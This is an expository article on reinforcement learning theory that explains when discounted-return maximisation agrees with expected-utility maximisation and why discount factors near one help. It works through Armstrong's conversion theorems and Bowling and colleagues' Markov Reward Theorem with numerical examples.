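# When maximising expected discounted return also maximises expected utility, and the role of a discount factor close to one

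## Rewards, returns and expected utility

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect reward. Dynamic programming is an older family of methods for computing good behaviour in an environment whose workings are already known. Both usually look for the behaviour that gives the largest sum of rewards on average, with each reward reduced by a fixed factor for every step of delay. The standard account in decision theory, the study of rational choice, instead gives an agent a utility, which is a number, for each possible outcome. A rational agent then chooses the option with the highest average utility.

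Maximising expected discounted return and maximising expected utility both mean maximising the average of a number, and sometimes the two aims coincide. In other cases, an agent that maximises its expected discounted return does something that its designer, who cares about a final result, would never have chosen. A discount factor closer to one often fixes this. Telling these cases apart requires understanding both frameworks in some detail.

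### The discounted return

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that fixes the probabilities of the next state and reward from the current state and action alone. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describe the Markov assumption as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office and whose state is its battery level, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge.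 The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs out and it has to be rescued.

A history is the sequence of states and actions that the agent goes through (or of observations and actions, if the agent cannot see the whole state). A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does, or with what probabilities, after each history. The discounted return of a history is the sum

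G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. Sutton and Barto call γ the discount rate. Economists keep that name for the interest-like rate ρ in γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so that a rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a factor of about 0.952.

An optimal policy is one whose expected return, from every state, is at least as high as that of any other policy. Every finite Markov decision process has one, but which policy is optimal can depend on γ. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows this with a single choice that repeats forever. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. Always going left has a return of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and always going right has 2γ times that return, so right is better exactly when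 γ exceeds one half. The discount factor is therefore part of the agent's objective, even when an engineer treats it as a technical setting.

Engineers have technical reasons to pick a discount factor below one. If the process never ends and γ equals 1, the sum of rewards can be infinite, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has the same total as an agent that earns 2. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, every return is finite. A factor below one also helps computation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The standard algorithms repeatedly re-estimate the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it, and with γ below 1 each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Neither reason depends on later rewards mattering less. If every episode ends, γ can be 1, and for endless tasks some researchers maximise the average reward per step instead.

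How far ahead does a discounting agent look? Suppose the reward is 1 at every step. Everything after the first reward is the same endless sum again, one step later, so G = 1 + γG, and hence

G = 1/(1 − γ).

With a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. An agent that did not discount but stopped after 10 or 1,000 steps would collect the same total, which is why people call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. It is also the average number of steps in a process that continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. In such a process, the agent collects the reward at step t with probability γᵗ, so its expected total without discounting equals the discounted return. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) uses the general form of this equivalence, in which the weight on each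 step is the probability that the episode lasts at least that long.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. A share γ^H of the total weight lies beyond the first H steps, and with H = 1/(1 − γ) that share is more than a third at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. Theorists who need a stricter horizon choose a tolerance, which is the largest share of the weight that may lie beyond it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps that meets the chosen tolerance. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the formula as the logarithm of the tolerance to base γ, rounded up. The table applies this formula with a tolerance of 1 per cent.

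| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps that carry 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | less than 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 0.000027 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 0.90 |

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 30,000 a hundred steps from now. Any fixed discount factor below one can cause this kind of problem because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) points out, every effective horizon is too short for some task.

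### Lotteries and utility functions

In decision theory, an agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Here the outcomes are histories. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

One can read that definition in two directions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. Either the utilities come first and settle what the agent ought to prefer, or the preferences come first and the utilities are a way of writing them down. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the second direction. They proved in 1947 that a utility function exists for any agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

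- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Having no view at all is not allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

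Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate independence with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a flip of the same coin between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. Continuity requires that the person be indifferent between having the middle of the three foods for certain and flipping a coin, weighted in some way, between the best and the worst.

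When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof is short and shows how the utilities are determined. For example, a rover may come back with a rock sample, come back empty, or get lost. The best outcome (the sample) has utility 1 and the worst (the loss) has utility 0. By continuity, the rover's owner finds an empty return exactly as good as some gamble between the sample and the loss. If that gamble gives a 40 per cent chance of the sample, an empty return has utility 0.4. Independence allows one to replace the empty return in any lottery over the three outcomes with this equivalent gamble, which leaves a gamble between the sample and the loss alone. The probability of the sample in that final gamble is the expected utility of the original lottery. The owner prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, and therefore prefers higher expected utility. The converse also holds: anyone who maximises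 the expectation of some utility function satisfies all four axioms.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two extremes was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no preferences, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the order of temperatures. Bowling and colleagues include a proof that two utility functions rank all lotteries alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. It is therefore meaningful to say that the step from loss to empty return is two thirds as large as the step from empty return to sample, but not to call the sample "twice as good" as an empty return.

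This freedom only partly carries over to rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Adding a constant c to every reward does not change it either if the task never ends, because every return increases by c/(1 − γ). If the task can end, adding a constant can change the ranking, because longer histories include the constant more times. For example, a robot that gets −1 for each step it spends in a maze will try to leave quickly. If it gets +1 per step instead, and nothing more once it is out, its best policy is to stay inside for ever.

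The theorem does not require the agent to calculate utilities. It also does not require utility to be proportional to money or any other countable quantity. A person who prefers a certain $50 to a 50% chance of $100 violates none of the axioms, because the second $50 can add less utility than the first.

### Same best policy and same ranking

A policy, together with an environment, produces a lottery over histories. The probability of any finite history is a product, over its steps, of the environment's probability for each observation and the policy's probability for each action. Choosing a policy is therefore choosing a lottery, and the theorem applies. (For tasks without an end, Bowling and colleagues compare the lotteries over the first n steps, and rank one policy at least as high as another if its lottery is at least as good for every n from some point on.)

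The discounted return assigns a number to each history, so it is a utility function over histories. In this sense, an agent that maximises expected discounted return always maximises expected utility. This result is not very interesting, because it just infers the agent's preferences from its rewards, and any agent that maximises a number has preferences that fit that number.

The substantive question is whether an agent that maximises some expected discounted return also maximises the expected value of a utility function that somebody already has before any rewards are specified. That utility function might represent a patient's wish to be cured, or a company's wish to have as many parcels as possible delivered by the evening.

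Maximising expected return can agree with maximising expected utility in two senses. The two objectives have the same best policy if every policy that maximises expected return also maximises expected utility. The definition says "every" because if all rewards were zero, all policies would maximise expected return, and some of them would maximise expected utility by accident. The two objectives have the same ranking if, for any two policies, one has the higher expected return exactly when it has the higher expected utility.

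The parcel company's utility is the number of parcels its robot delivers in the day, no matter when, and the robot's reward at each step is the number it delivers at that step. The robot has three possible rounds. On the town round it delivers 10 parcels at step 5, on the village round 6 at step 10, and on the street round 4 at step 0.

| Policy | Utility | Return at γ = 0.8 | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
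| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town | 10 | 3.28 | 5.90 | 9.51 |
| Village | 6 | 0.64 | 2.09 | 5.43 |
| Street | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At γ = 0.9, the town round has the highest discounted return and is also the company's first choice. But the village round, which the company ranks second, has the lowest. At γ = 0.8, the round with the highest discounted return is no longer the company's first choice. At γ = 0.99, ranking the three rounds by discounted return gives the company's order.

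The robot and the company still rank some policies differently, because a policy may also choose at random. Suppose the robot does the town round with probability 0.3 and the street round otherwise. The expected number of parcels is 5.8, so the company prefers the village round, but the expected return at γ = 0.99 is about 5.65, so the robot prefers the gamble. With these rewards, only γ = 1 ranks every such mixture as the company does. This is to be expected, because preferences over gambles determine a utility function up to positive scaling and an added constant.

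Agreement on the best policy is enough if the agent can find and carry out that policy, but often it cannot. Sutton and Barto note that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice, because doing so takes too much computation. An agent that has to settle for a lesser policy chooses by how the remaining policies are ranked. If the road to the town is closed, for example, the robot with γ = 0.9 does the street round when the company would have wanted the village. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction in what it counts as a task. Its imaginary designer, Alice, can ask a learning agent, Bob, for any policy from an acceptable set, or can specify an ordering of policies that the rewards have to respect.

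### Where the question comes from

Economists were the first to study discounting. In 1937, Paul Samuelson proposed valuing a stream of consumption by adding up the utility of each period, with weights that fall by a constant factor from one period to the next. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans showed that a few conditions on preferences over infinite streams imply some degree of impatience. In this tradition, called discounted utility, the discount factor describes the person's preferences. Someone with a factor of 0.9 cares less about later periods, and it would be a mistake to correct that factor.

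In reinforcement learning, Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he stated in 2004 and Michael Littman also championed, holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is the reward. If this is right, a designer can find rewards to match any sensible goal. Skalse and Abate argue that it is wrong in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022). They prove that a single reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express certain tasks that involve several objectives, aversion to risk, or goals about what could happen as well as what does.

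Bowling and colleagues make the hypothesis precise and show that, in their version, it holds for such rewards exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms above and a fifth, about time, which also determines the discounting. They show that one standard counterexample, maximising one quantity while keeping another above a limit, violates independence and continuity, and that a risk-averse one violates the axiom about time. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. According to both, some objectives people actually write down have no reward of this kind, and learning that such an objective violates an axiom does not help a designer who holds it.

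## Turning a reward into a utility function, and a utility function into a reward

Bowling and colleagues need their fifth axiom only because they want a reward that depends on the latest step alone. If the reward at each step may depend on the whole history so far, converting between rewards and utility functions is much easier. In a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, one can turn any reward into a utility function, and any utility function into a reward, without changing the ranking of policies. In a task without an end, one can still turn any bounded reward into a utility function, but some utility functions can't be turned into a reward. Stuart Armstrong proved a theorem for each of these four cases in *Utility versus Reward function*, an April 2018 post on the forum LessWrong.

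### From reward to utility

*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the reward at each step as a function of every observation and action up to that step. The discounted return of a history can still serve as its utility U(h), just as it does when rewards depend only on the latest step. Armstrong's first theorem covers tasks that end, where the return has finitely many terms and any γ works, including 1. The third covers tasks that never end, where γ must be below 1 and the rewards must be bounded. If every reward lies between −R and R, every utility lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, utilities lie between −100 and 100.

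The two objectives also agree if the agent reconsiders its plan partway through. After m steps, the next reward has a weight of 1 in the return from that point, but γᵐ in the utility function. The utility of the whole history equals the discounted rewards already received plus γᵐ times the return from that point. The agent can't change the rewards already received, and multiplying the return by a positive number doesn't affect which policy is best.

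### From utility to reward when the task ends

Bowling and colleagues set the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step causes. Suppose a gardening robot decides on each of three days whether to water a plant. The utility is 0 if it never waters, 5 if it waters once, 8 if it waters twice and 4 if it waters three times, since too much water harms the plant. If we value an unfinished history as though the robot will not water again, the first watering earns 5, the second 3 and the third −4. A robot that waters on the first and third days earns 5, 0 and 3, which add up to 8, the utility of watering twice.

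This works for any utility function because the sum telescopes. Writing h₀ for the empty history and hₜ for the history after t steps, the total reward over three steps is

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀).

The intermediate utilities cancel, and u(h₀) is the same for every policy.

The construction requires a utility for unfinished histories, although the owner may care only about finished ones. Armstrong therefore defines the value V(h) of an unfinished history as the expected utility if the agent follows a reference policy from then on. The reward at each step is the change in V. When the task ends, V(h) equals the actual utility U(h), so the rewards add up to U(h) − V(h₀), where h₀ is the initial history. By Armstrong's second theorem, maximising these rewards leads to the same policies as maximising U, whatever the reference policy.

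The individual rewards do depend on the reference policy. The table gives them for the robot that waters on the first and third days.

| Reference policy | V at the start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never water again | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Water every remaining day | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Do whatever is best from here | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row the total is 8 minus the value at the start. In the last row, where the reference policy is optimal, a good action earns 0 on average and a mistake earns less. For example, the agent immediately loses 4 for a third watering. An agent with these rewards doesn't need to look ahead, and would choose well even with a discount factor of zero. How far ahead an agent has to look therefore depends on how its designer has distributed the rewards over time. However, to compute the rewards in the last row,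 the designer must already have solved the task.

### The same conversion under discounting

If γ is below 1, the changes in utility no longer cancel. Suppose that u(h₀) = 0, that the task has n steps, and that the designer pays the plain changes in utility anyway. Collecting the terms for each utility gives

G = γⁿ⁻¹u(hₙ) + (1 − γ)[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + … + γⁿ⁻²u(hₙ₋₁)].

The weights add up to 1, so the agent maximises a weighted average of the final utility and the utilities along the way. In a task of 100 steps, the final utility has a weight of 0.91 at γ = 0.999, 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00003 at γ = 0.9. In the garden, a robot with γ = 0.7 ranks watering every day (a return of 5.14) above watering on the first day only (a return of 5), although the final utilities are 4 and 5 respectively. This is because the return for watering every day also includes the second day, when the plant was at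 8.

To restore the cancellation, the designer has to multiply the reward at step t by γ to the power −t:

rₜ = γ⁻ᵗ[V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)].

Discounting then multiplies this reward by γᵗ, which cancels the multiplier, so the return is again U(h) − V(h₀). (Armstrong numbers the steps from 1 and leaves the multiplier out of the first reward, so the first step gets slightly too little weight. Dividing that reward by γ corrects this.) The multiplier can become very large.

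| γ | Multiplier at step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 37,600 | 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,200 |
| 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

This is the first reason to use a discount factor near one. At γ = 0.9, an improvement of one unit of utility at step 100 requires a reward of 37,600, and a learning algorithm must handle values that are tens of thousands of times larger in late states than in early ones. At γ = 0.999, the required reward is 1.1. Over 100 steps, a designer who omits the multiplier makes a small error at γ = 0.999 but a very large one at γ = 0.9.

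### Tasks without an end

In a task that never ends, there is no last step at which V turns into the actual utility. Armstrong's fourth theorem therefore requires that the utility function "asymptotically ignores the future". This means that after enough steps, any two policies for the rest of the task must have arbitrarily close expected utilities, whatever the history so far. Under this condition, the reward with the multiplier γ⁻ᵗ again leads to the same choices as the utility function, but the reward may grow without limit even if the utility is bounded.

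In Armstrong's example, an agent can choose a or b at every step, and each a it chooses at step t adds βᵗ to its utility. If the reference policy is "always b", each a raises V by βᵗ, so the reward for it is (β/γ)ᵗ. With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, this is 1.1ᵗ, or about 13,800 at step 100. The rewards grow without limit when β is larger than γ. (The post has this inequality the wrong way round.) Raising γ to 0.99 stops the growth completely, because the reward for each a is then 1 at every step. If each a adds 1/(t + 1)² to the utility instead, the rewards eventually grow without limit for every γ below 1, but at γ = 0.999 they don't rise above 1 until almost step 20,000.

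These cases follow a general rule, which comes from how little the distant future can matter to a discounting agent. Take two histories that agree for the first n steps. They have earned the same rewards up to that point, and if no reward is larger than R in absolute value, everything after it contributes at most Rγⁿ/(1 − γ) to either return, up or down. The two returns therefore differ by at most

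2Rγⁿ/(1 − γ).

A utility function that ranks all lotteries as this return does can only be a rescaled version of it, so the difference in utility between histories that agree for n steps must also shrink at least as fast as γⁿ. Conversely, suppose that this difference is at most Cγⁿ for some constant C. Then V changes by at most Cγᵗ at step t, and the reward, which is this change multiplied by γ⁻ᵗ, is at most C in absolute value. So a bounded reward exists exactly when the differences in utility shrink at least as fast as γⁿ, and a larger γ makes this condition easier to satisfy.

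Game theorists call payoffs "continuous at infinity" if they have the weaker property that the differences shrink to zero, however slowly. Weinstein and Yildiz (2009), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games*, credit the definition to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1983 and remark that most games in economics satisfy it, including repeated games with discounting.

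If a utility function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, an idealised agent that takes every computable environment into account, from discounted returns to other utility functions, and shows that an optimal policy exists for every continuous one. In its example of how this can fail without continuity, an agent gets a single undiscounted payment of 1 − 1/t when it first takes a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the payment, but the agent gets nothing if it never acts, so no policy is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the best time to act is step 4, and with 0.999 it is step 32.

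Continuity also makes a goal learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider an agent that does not know the probabilities of its environment and has to learn by sampling. They prove that, for a continuous utility function, the agent can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a limited number of samples, and that this limit doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. Their proof cuts off every history at a step after which the utility can change only by a small amount. It then treats each history up to that step as a separate state, gives the whole utility as a reward at the cut-off, and applies a known algorithm for finite tasks.

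### Only a, never b

Armstrong also gives a utility function for which the construction fails. The agent again chooses a or b at every step. Its utility is 1 if it chooses a forever, and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the reference policy is "always b", it will choose b next however many a's the agent has chosen, so V is 0 after every history and every reward is 0. Every policy therefore earns a total reward of 0, although "always a" has a utility of 1 and every policy that is certain to choose b at some point has a utility of 0.

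The choice of reference policy causes this problem. The telescoping sum gives the right answer if V approaches the actual utility along every history, but with "always b", V stays at 0 along the one history whose utility is 1. With "always a" as the reference policy, V is 1 until the first b and 0 from then on. The reward is then 0 at every step except the first b, where it is −γ⁻ᵗ. After discounting, this penalty is −1 no matter when the first b occurs. The return is 0 for the history without a b and −1 for every other history, which is the utility minus 1. An unbounded reward can therefore represent this utility function, even though the function fails the condition in the fourth theorem, which is sufficient but not necessary.

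If utility depends only on whether the agent ever chooses b, no bounded reward gives discounted returns that rank histories in the same way. Suppose one did, with rewards between −R and R and a discount factor γ < 1. Compare the history that consists only of a's with one that has its first b after n a's. They agree for n steps, so their returns differ by at most 2Rγⁿ/(1 − γ). All histories that contain a b have the same utility, so they must have the same return. The return of "always a" must therefore be within 2Rγⁿ/(1 − γ) of that shared return for every n, so the two must be equal. But then the agent would be indifferent between never choosing b and choosing it, which contradicts the utility function. With a discount factor closer to one, the bound shrinks more slowly but still goes to zero. For R = 1, it is about 0.0005 after 100 steps at γ = 0.9, and takes about 15,000 steps to become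 that small at γ = 0.999.

A bounded reward can still have the same best policy as the utility function. If the agent gets 1 for each a and 0 for each b, "always a" has the highest return at any γ above 0 and below 1, but the reward ranks other policies incorrectly. For example, one policy flips a coin at the start and chooses b on the first step only if it comes up heads, then always chooses a. Another chooses a for 1,000 steps, b once, and then a again forever. Their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0. At γ = 0.999, "always a" has a return of 1,000. The first policy's expected return is 0.5 lower and the second's is only 0.37 lower, so the agent prefers the second policy even though its expected utility is lower.

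Choosing a reward can require knowing the environment, even if the reward only has to give the right best policy. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) study goals such as eventually reaching a certain state or never entering one. For both kinds of goal, they prove that no choice of bounded rewards and discount factor gives the right best policy for all transition probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the whole history.

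The proof compares a quick but risky route to a goal with a slow but certain one. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. One action takes it there immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. The other takes it to a waiting room, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the goal at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually. At γ = 0.99, the slow route has an expected return of 0.09, so the agent takes the risky one. At γ = 0.9999, the slow route's expected return is 0.909, and the agent correctly chooses to wait. But if the chance per step is 1 in 100,000, the slow route's expected return at γ = 0.9999 is only 0.09 again. For any discount factor below one, there is an environment slow enough to make the agent choose the wrong route.

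### What a reward with a memory costs

One difficulty in converting a utility function into a reward is computing V, which requires predicting how the reference policy would fare after every history. Armstrong therefore limits the equivalence to agents whose probabilities are perfect. In practice, according to Armstrong, utility functions are most useful to a designer who knows which outcomes are ideal but not how to reach them, while rewards are most useful to one who knows which moves are good.

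A reward equal to the change in utility can also require a lot of memory. In general it depends on everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Treating each history as a separate state, as Yang and colleagues do in their proof, always makes such a reward Markov, but this can require a huge number of states. If a robot has ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that when the number of histories grows exponentially, even writing down a policy that depends on them may be infeasible.

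Many utility functions need far less memory than that. The gardening robot only has to count its waterings. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general device for such cases, the reward machine, which has a small number of internal states and moves between them as events occur. In its mining example, an agent earns 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace, 1.1 for bringing platinum, and nothing if it steps on a trap or does things in the wrong order. The machine's state records what the agent has collected. Adding this state to the environment's state makes the reward Markov again, so standard algorithms work.

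Such a machine cannot implement the multiplier γ⁻ᵗ when the task has no end. A machine with finitely many states, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, can output only finitely many different rewards, so its rewards are bounded. For "only a, never b", one bit is enough to record whether the agent has ever chosen b, but the size of the penalty depends on the step number, which grows without limit.

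## The axioms that make utility a discounted sum of rewards

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone do not require any relation between the utilities of two histories that differ only in their first step. A reward that depends on the latest step requires preferences with more structure. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds further axioms to these four and derives the form of utility that results from each addition.

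These further axioms matter for getting the same ranking of policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a much simpler reward works if only the best policy has to match and the designer already knows it. This reward is 1 whenever the agent acts as that policy would, and −1 otherwise.

### Preferences that ignore the past

The first additional axiom is memorylessness. Let a step x consist of a state, an action and the next state, and let A be a lottery over what happens after that step. Write x·A for the lottery in which x comes first and A follows. Preferences are memoryless if, for every step x and all lotteries A and B that can follow it, the agent prefers x·A to x·B exactly when it prefers A to B.

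For example, a traveller might go to a city by night bus or by train, then spend the day at a museum or on the beach. Memorylessness requires the traveller's preference between the museum and the beach to be the same after either journey. A traveller who prefers the museum after the train but the beach after a sleepless night on the bus violates the axiom. Including tiredness in the state would remove the violation, because the axiom only compares futures that start from the same state.

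For memoryless preferences, the utility of a step x followed by a history h is

u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x)·u(h),

where r(x) is a reward for the step and m(x) is a positive multiplier. The proof relies on the uniqueness of utility up to positive scaling and an added constant.

1. Choose a utility function u that is 0 for the empty history, in which nothing happens. Adding a constant to any utility function makes this possible.
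2. Fix a step x and define a second function, v(h) = u(x·h), which is the utility of the future h when x comes before it. Putting x in front of every history in a lottery leaves the probabilities as they were, so the expected value of v over A is the expected utility of x·A. The function v therefore ranks futures as the agent ranks them after x.
3. By memorylessness, this is also how u ranks them. Uniqueness then gives v(h) = r(x) + m(x)·u(h) for some constant r(x) and some positive m(x).

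If h is the empty history, u(h) is 0, so r(x) is simply the utility of taking the step and stopping there. Applying the formula repeatedly to a longer history gives

u = r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃ + …

If every multiplier equals γ, this is the discounted return. In general, the multiplier can differ from step to step, and it measures how much a step magnifies or shrinks the differences between the futures that come after it. (Exponential utility of an undiscounted total, a common model of risk aversion, also has this form.)

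The traveller's preferences might have these numbers, with the museum worth 10 and the beach worth 8:

| Journey | r | m | Followed by the museum | Followed by the beach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night bus | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Train | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

The bus is cheap, so it is the better journey if nothing follows it, and the museum is the better day. But the bus followed by the museum is worse than the train followed by the beach, because the bus tires the traveller, who then enjoys everything less. Memorylessness allows this because it requires the two days to be ranked the same way after either journey, but does not determine how a history with two better parts compares with one that has two worse parts.

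Memorylessness is enough to make planning simple, because it means that the past only adds a constant to the utility of the whole history and multiplies the utility of the future by a positive number. Neither affects which future is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that some optimal policy therefore depends only on the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined expected utility.

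### When every multiplier is one

Their additivity axiom is stronger than memorylessness. Consider two gambles that, with the same probability, lead through the same past to some future, and otherwise lead to some other outcome. Additivity requires that replacing this past with another in both gambles never change which gamble the agent prefers. Memorylessness requires this only when the other outcome is the same in both gambles.

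To see what this does to the multipliers, take a fair coin and a history h whose utility is not zero. One gamble gives h on heads and nothing on tails, and the other gives nothing on heads and h on tails. They are the same lottery, so the agent is indifferent. Now put a step x at the beginning of the heads branch in both. By additivity, the agent is still indifferent, so

½[r(x) + m(x)·u(h)] = ½r(x) + ½u(h),

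and therefore m(x) = 1. Utility is then the plain sum of the rewards, and two better parts always make a better whole. The traveller above violates additivity.

Additive preferences can still lead to discounted behaviour if the environment might end at any step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that changing the probability of ending at each step from q to 1 − γ(1 − q) reproduces a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a 2 per cent chance of ending becomes about 3 per cent.

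Their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, covers goals for which only the final state matters. They give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, unlike gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where judges score the whole performance. Path-obliviousness implies additivity and makes all routes between the same two states equally good. Each state therefore has a number φ, equal to the total reward on any route to it from a fixed starting state. The utility of a history is φ at its end minus φ at its beginning, and the reward for a step is the change in φ. This is the same change-in-utility reward as in the gardening example, but here it needs no memory because φ depends only on the state.

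### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues write the discount factor into their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Their agent has preferences over lotteries on finite histories before anyone specifies an environment, so any step can come before any history. The axiom requires a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 for each step x, such that for all lotteries A and B the agent is indifferent between two gambles:

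- x followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(x)), and otherwise B immediately;
- x followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(x)), and otherwise A immediately.

The step x is equally likely in both gambles, so its own reward makes no difference. The gambles differ only in which of the two futures has to wait until after x. Writing out the expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(x) gives u(x·A) + γ(x)u(B) = u(x·B) + γ(x)u(A), or

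u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting x in front of two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(x). The delayed future has to be more likely than the immediate one to make up for this.

| γ(x) | Probability of the delayed future | Probability of the immediate future | Loss from delaying the better future, if both are equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6667 | 0.3333 | 25% of the difference |
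| 0.9 | 0.5263 | 0.4737 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column replaces the axiom's probabilities with a fair coin. Suppose that A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and x has no reward. At γ = 0.5, delaying A gives an expected utility of ½·5 + ½·4 = 4.5, and delaying B gives ½·2 + ½·10 = 6. Delaying A instead of B therefore loses 1.5, a quarter of the difference in value between them. At γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.03. In general, the loss is (1 − γ)/2 of the difference, so an agent with a discount factor close to one is almost indifferent to which of two futures it delays by a step, and an agent with a discount factor of exactly one is indifferent, however much better one future is.

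Longer delays matter more. If 100 steps come first, at γ = 0.99, delaying the better future costs almost a third of the difference.

Bowling and colleagues' main result, the Markov Reward Theorem, is that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(x), a discount γ(x) between 0 and 1 and a utility function u such that

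- the empty history has utility 0;
- u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)·u(h) for every step x and history h;
- the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

To derive the formula from the axioms, let A be the lottery that gives a history h with certainty, and let B be the empty history. The empty history has zero utility, so u(x·h) = u(x) + γ(x)u(h), where r(x) = u(x) is again the utility of the step alone. Conversely, the formula makes u(x·A) − γ(x)u(A) equal to r(x) for every lottery A. The expression therefore has the same value for any two lotteries A and B, and rearranging that equality gives the indifference. A version of the theorem is also available in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

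The theorem greatly reduces the number of histories that a designer has to evaluate. If a step x occurs twice in a row, the total utility is r(x) + γ(x)r(x), so

γ(x) = u(x·x)/u(x) − 1

whenever u(x) is not zero. If a step is worth 4 and two such steps in a row are worth 7.6, its discount is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that ranks the empty history, each single step and each doubled step, and then compares each of them with gambles between the best and the worst. For a robot with ten possible combinations of observation and action, that makes 21 histories, whereas without the fifth axiom each of its 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps could have its own utility.

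Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(x) may also exceed 1, and to additivity if γ(x) = 1 at every step. The first equivalence also needs γ(x) to be positive, because after a step with γ(x) = 0 the agent is indifferent between all futures, which memorylessness does not allow unless the agent was already indifferent before the step. Compared with memorylessness, temporal γ-indifference therefore limits γ(x) to at most 1 and allows γ(x) = 0, which can mark the end of an episode.

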